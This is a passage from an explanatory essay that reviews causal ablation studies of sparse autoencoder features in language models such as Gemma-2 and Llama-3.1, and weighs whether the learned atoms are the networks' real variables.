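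They then removed 100 semantic atoms per tested layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the prompt that activated it most strongly. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic atom of matching size that was active at the same position. Removing the semantic atom changed the predicted token's score more in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic atoms, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

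The predictions were right, but the comparison was easy. The semantic atoms were selected because they point towards a particular token's output weights, and an arbitrary direction with the same alignment might have a similar effect. Each atom was also tested only on its most favourable prompt, which provides little evidence about weak or ordinary activations.

The attention results are harder to explain as a direct effect on the output. An attention head lets a token collect information from earlier tokens by comparing its query vector with their key vectors. Liu and Deng used the next layer's weights to predict which atoms would strongly influence a head's queries or keys. The SAE had learned its atoms without access to those weights. Removing a predicted query atom changed the attention pattern more than removing a matched atom in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, and the median effect was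 between 43 and 2,161 times as large. For keys, the corresponding figures were 88 to 98 per cent and 9 to 37 times.

### When an effect depends on the SAE

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied atoms that correspond to a single word, where the expected effect of removal is clear. They selected atoms that point towards one token's embedding much more than towards any other, and removed them wherever they were active in 4,096 text sequences. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE, this lowered the token's score significantly more than removing random atoms of similar strength did. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases where they compared the atoms with others equally well aligned with a token's embedding, which partly answers the objection to Liu and Deng's comparison.

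A significant effect can still be small. In Gemma-2-2B, removing an atom from the Gemma Scope SAEs lowered the token's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. Removals in early layers had more influence on the layers that followed. Cho and colleagues counted a model as compensating for a removal if the token's rank stayed within twice its original value. Models compensated for 96 to 98 per cent of atoms in the Llama Scope SAEs and 62 to 71 per cent in the Gemma Scope SAEs for the two Gemma 2 models.

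The paper's abstract presents this as a contrast between SAEs on the same base model. But the experiments used Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so the difference may come from the language models. Gemma-3-1B allows a fairer comparison because two kinds of SAE were available for it. The token kept its rank after 91 per cent of removals with Gemma Scope and 68 per cent with BatchTopK. An atom's causal role therefore seems to depend partly on the SAE, which is a problem for the view that atoms are simply parts of the network. If one SAE represents a concept with a single atom and another spreads it over several, removing one atom has different effects.

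Hoang and colleagues asked whether removing the same atom has the same effect in different contexts. They used three kinds of SAE on the middle of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 atoms. Some of the atoms were involved in recalling which country a city belongs to. Others were active in almost every example of tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt. For each atom, they compared the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens:

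| Atoms and SAE | Atoms tested | Atoms with one consistent direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and rule-following tasks, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 |
| Countries, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| Countries, TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| Countries, Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 |

Many of these atoms still affected the model's performance. Removing nine TopK atoms together reduced accuracy on a word-classification task from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing equally large random sets of similarly active atoms left an average accuracy of 94 per cent. The effect was much weaker for the ReLU SAE on a copying task, where accuracy fell to 96 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the random sets.

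An atom can have inconsistent effects and still be a variable the model uses. For example, a variable that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one text and "car" in another. The results do count against the view that an atom always pushes the output in the same direction. The large drops in accuracy came from removing whole sets of atoms, so they don't show that each atom is a separate variable.

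An atom can have a reliable effect without being such a variable. Suppose the later layers use only the sum of two atoms' strengths. Removing either atom changes the output, so both pass a removal test, but the network uses only one variable, the sum. Raising one strength by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 would reveal this, because the output would stay the same. Few published tests vary atoms together in this way.

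### The case for and against real atoms

The best argument for calling atoms real combines three kinds of evidence. By a rough calculation, a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with 40 active at a time can account for only about half the squared length of structureless noise in 768 dimensions. SAEs of that size account for 82 to 85 per cent of the squared length of Pythia-160M's activations, so they have found a good deal of structure. Many common atoms also reappear when SAEs are trained with new seeds or larger dictionaries. Finally, researchers can use some atoms, learned from activations alone, to predict from the model's weights how an intervention will change its attention. An accidental decomposition would be unlikely to have all these properties.

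A critic can explain each of these results without assuming that the atoms are the model's real features. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a few dominant directions could account for part of the good fit even if there are no sparse features. Stability may reflect the data and the training objective, as the animal example shows. And a prediction may succeed for any direction that the later layers respond to. A network has many such directions, and a mixture of two atoms could pass the same test.

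These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it, because they apply more to some atoms than to others. The evidence that an atom is a variable the model uses is fairly strong when the atom represents a single word in an early layer and has a predictable effect that equally aligned directions don't reproduce. There is almost no such evidence for an atom that represents a rare, abstract concept, is known only from the texts that activate it most, and has been found in only one SAE.

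The case against treating recovered atoms as the model's real features also has weaknesses. Dictionaries may differ because of training failures, in which case a better method could still find a unique set of atoms. The success of random atoms may be due more to weak tests than to flaws in SAEs. The animal-drawing network performs a single task in which only the list of species is sparse, and language models may be different.

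A more decisive experiment would compare atoms with artificial alternatives that match them in size, frequency and alignment with the later weights. For two atoms that are often active together, the alternatives could be their sum and difference. If the network uses the atoms themselves, the effects of changing one atom at a time should be simpler to predict from the weights than the effects of changing the mixtures. The predictions should also hold in ordinary contexts and for combinations that didn't occur in the SAE's training data. The forum post suggests a further sign, based on small theoretical models of superposition. These models suppress small errors along their feature directions, so a slight push along a variable the network uses should have a different effect from a push of the same size in an arbitrary direction.
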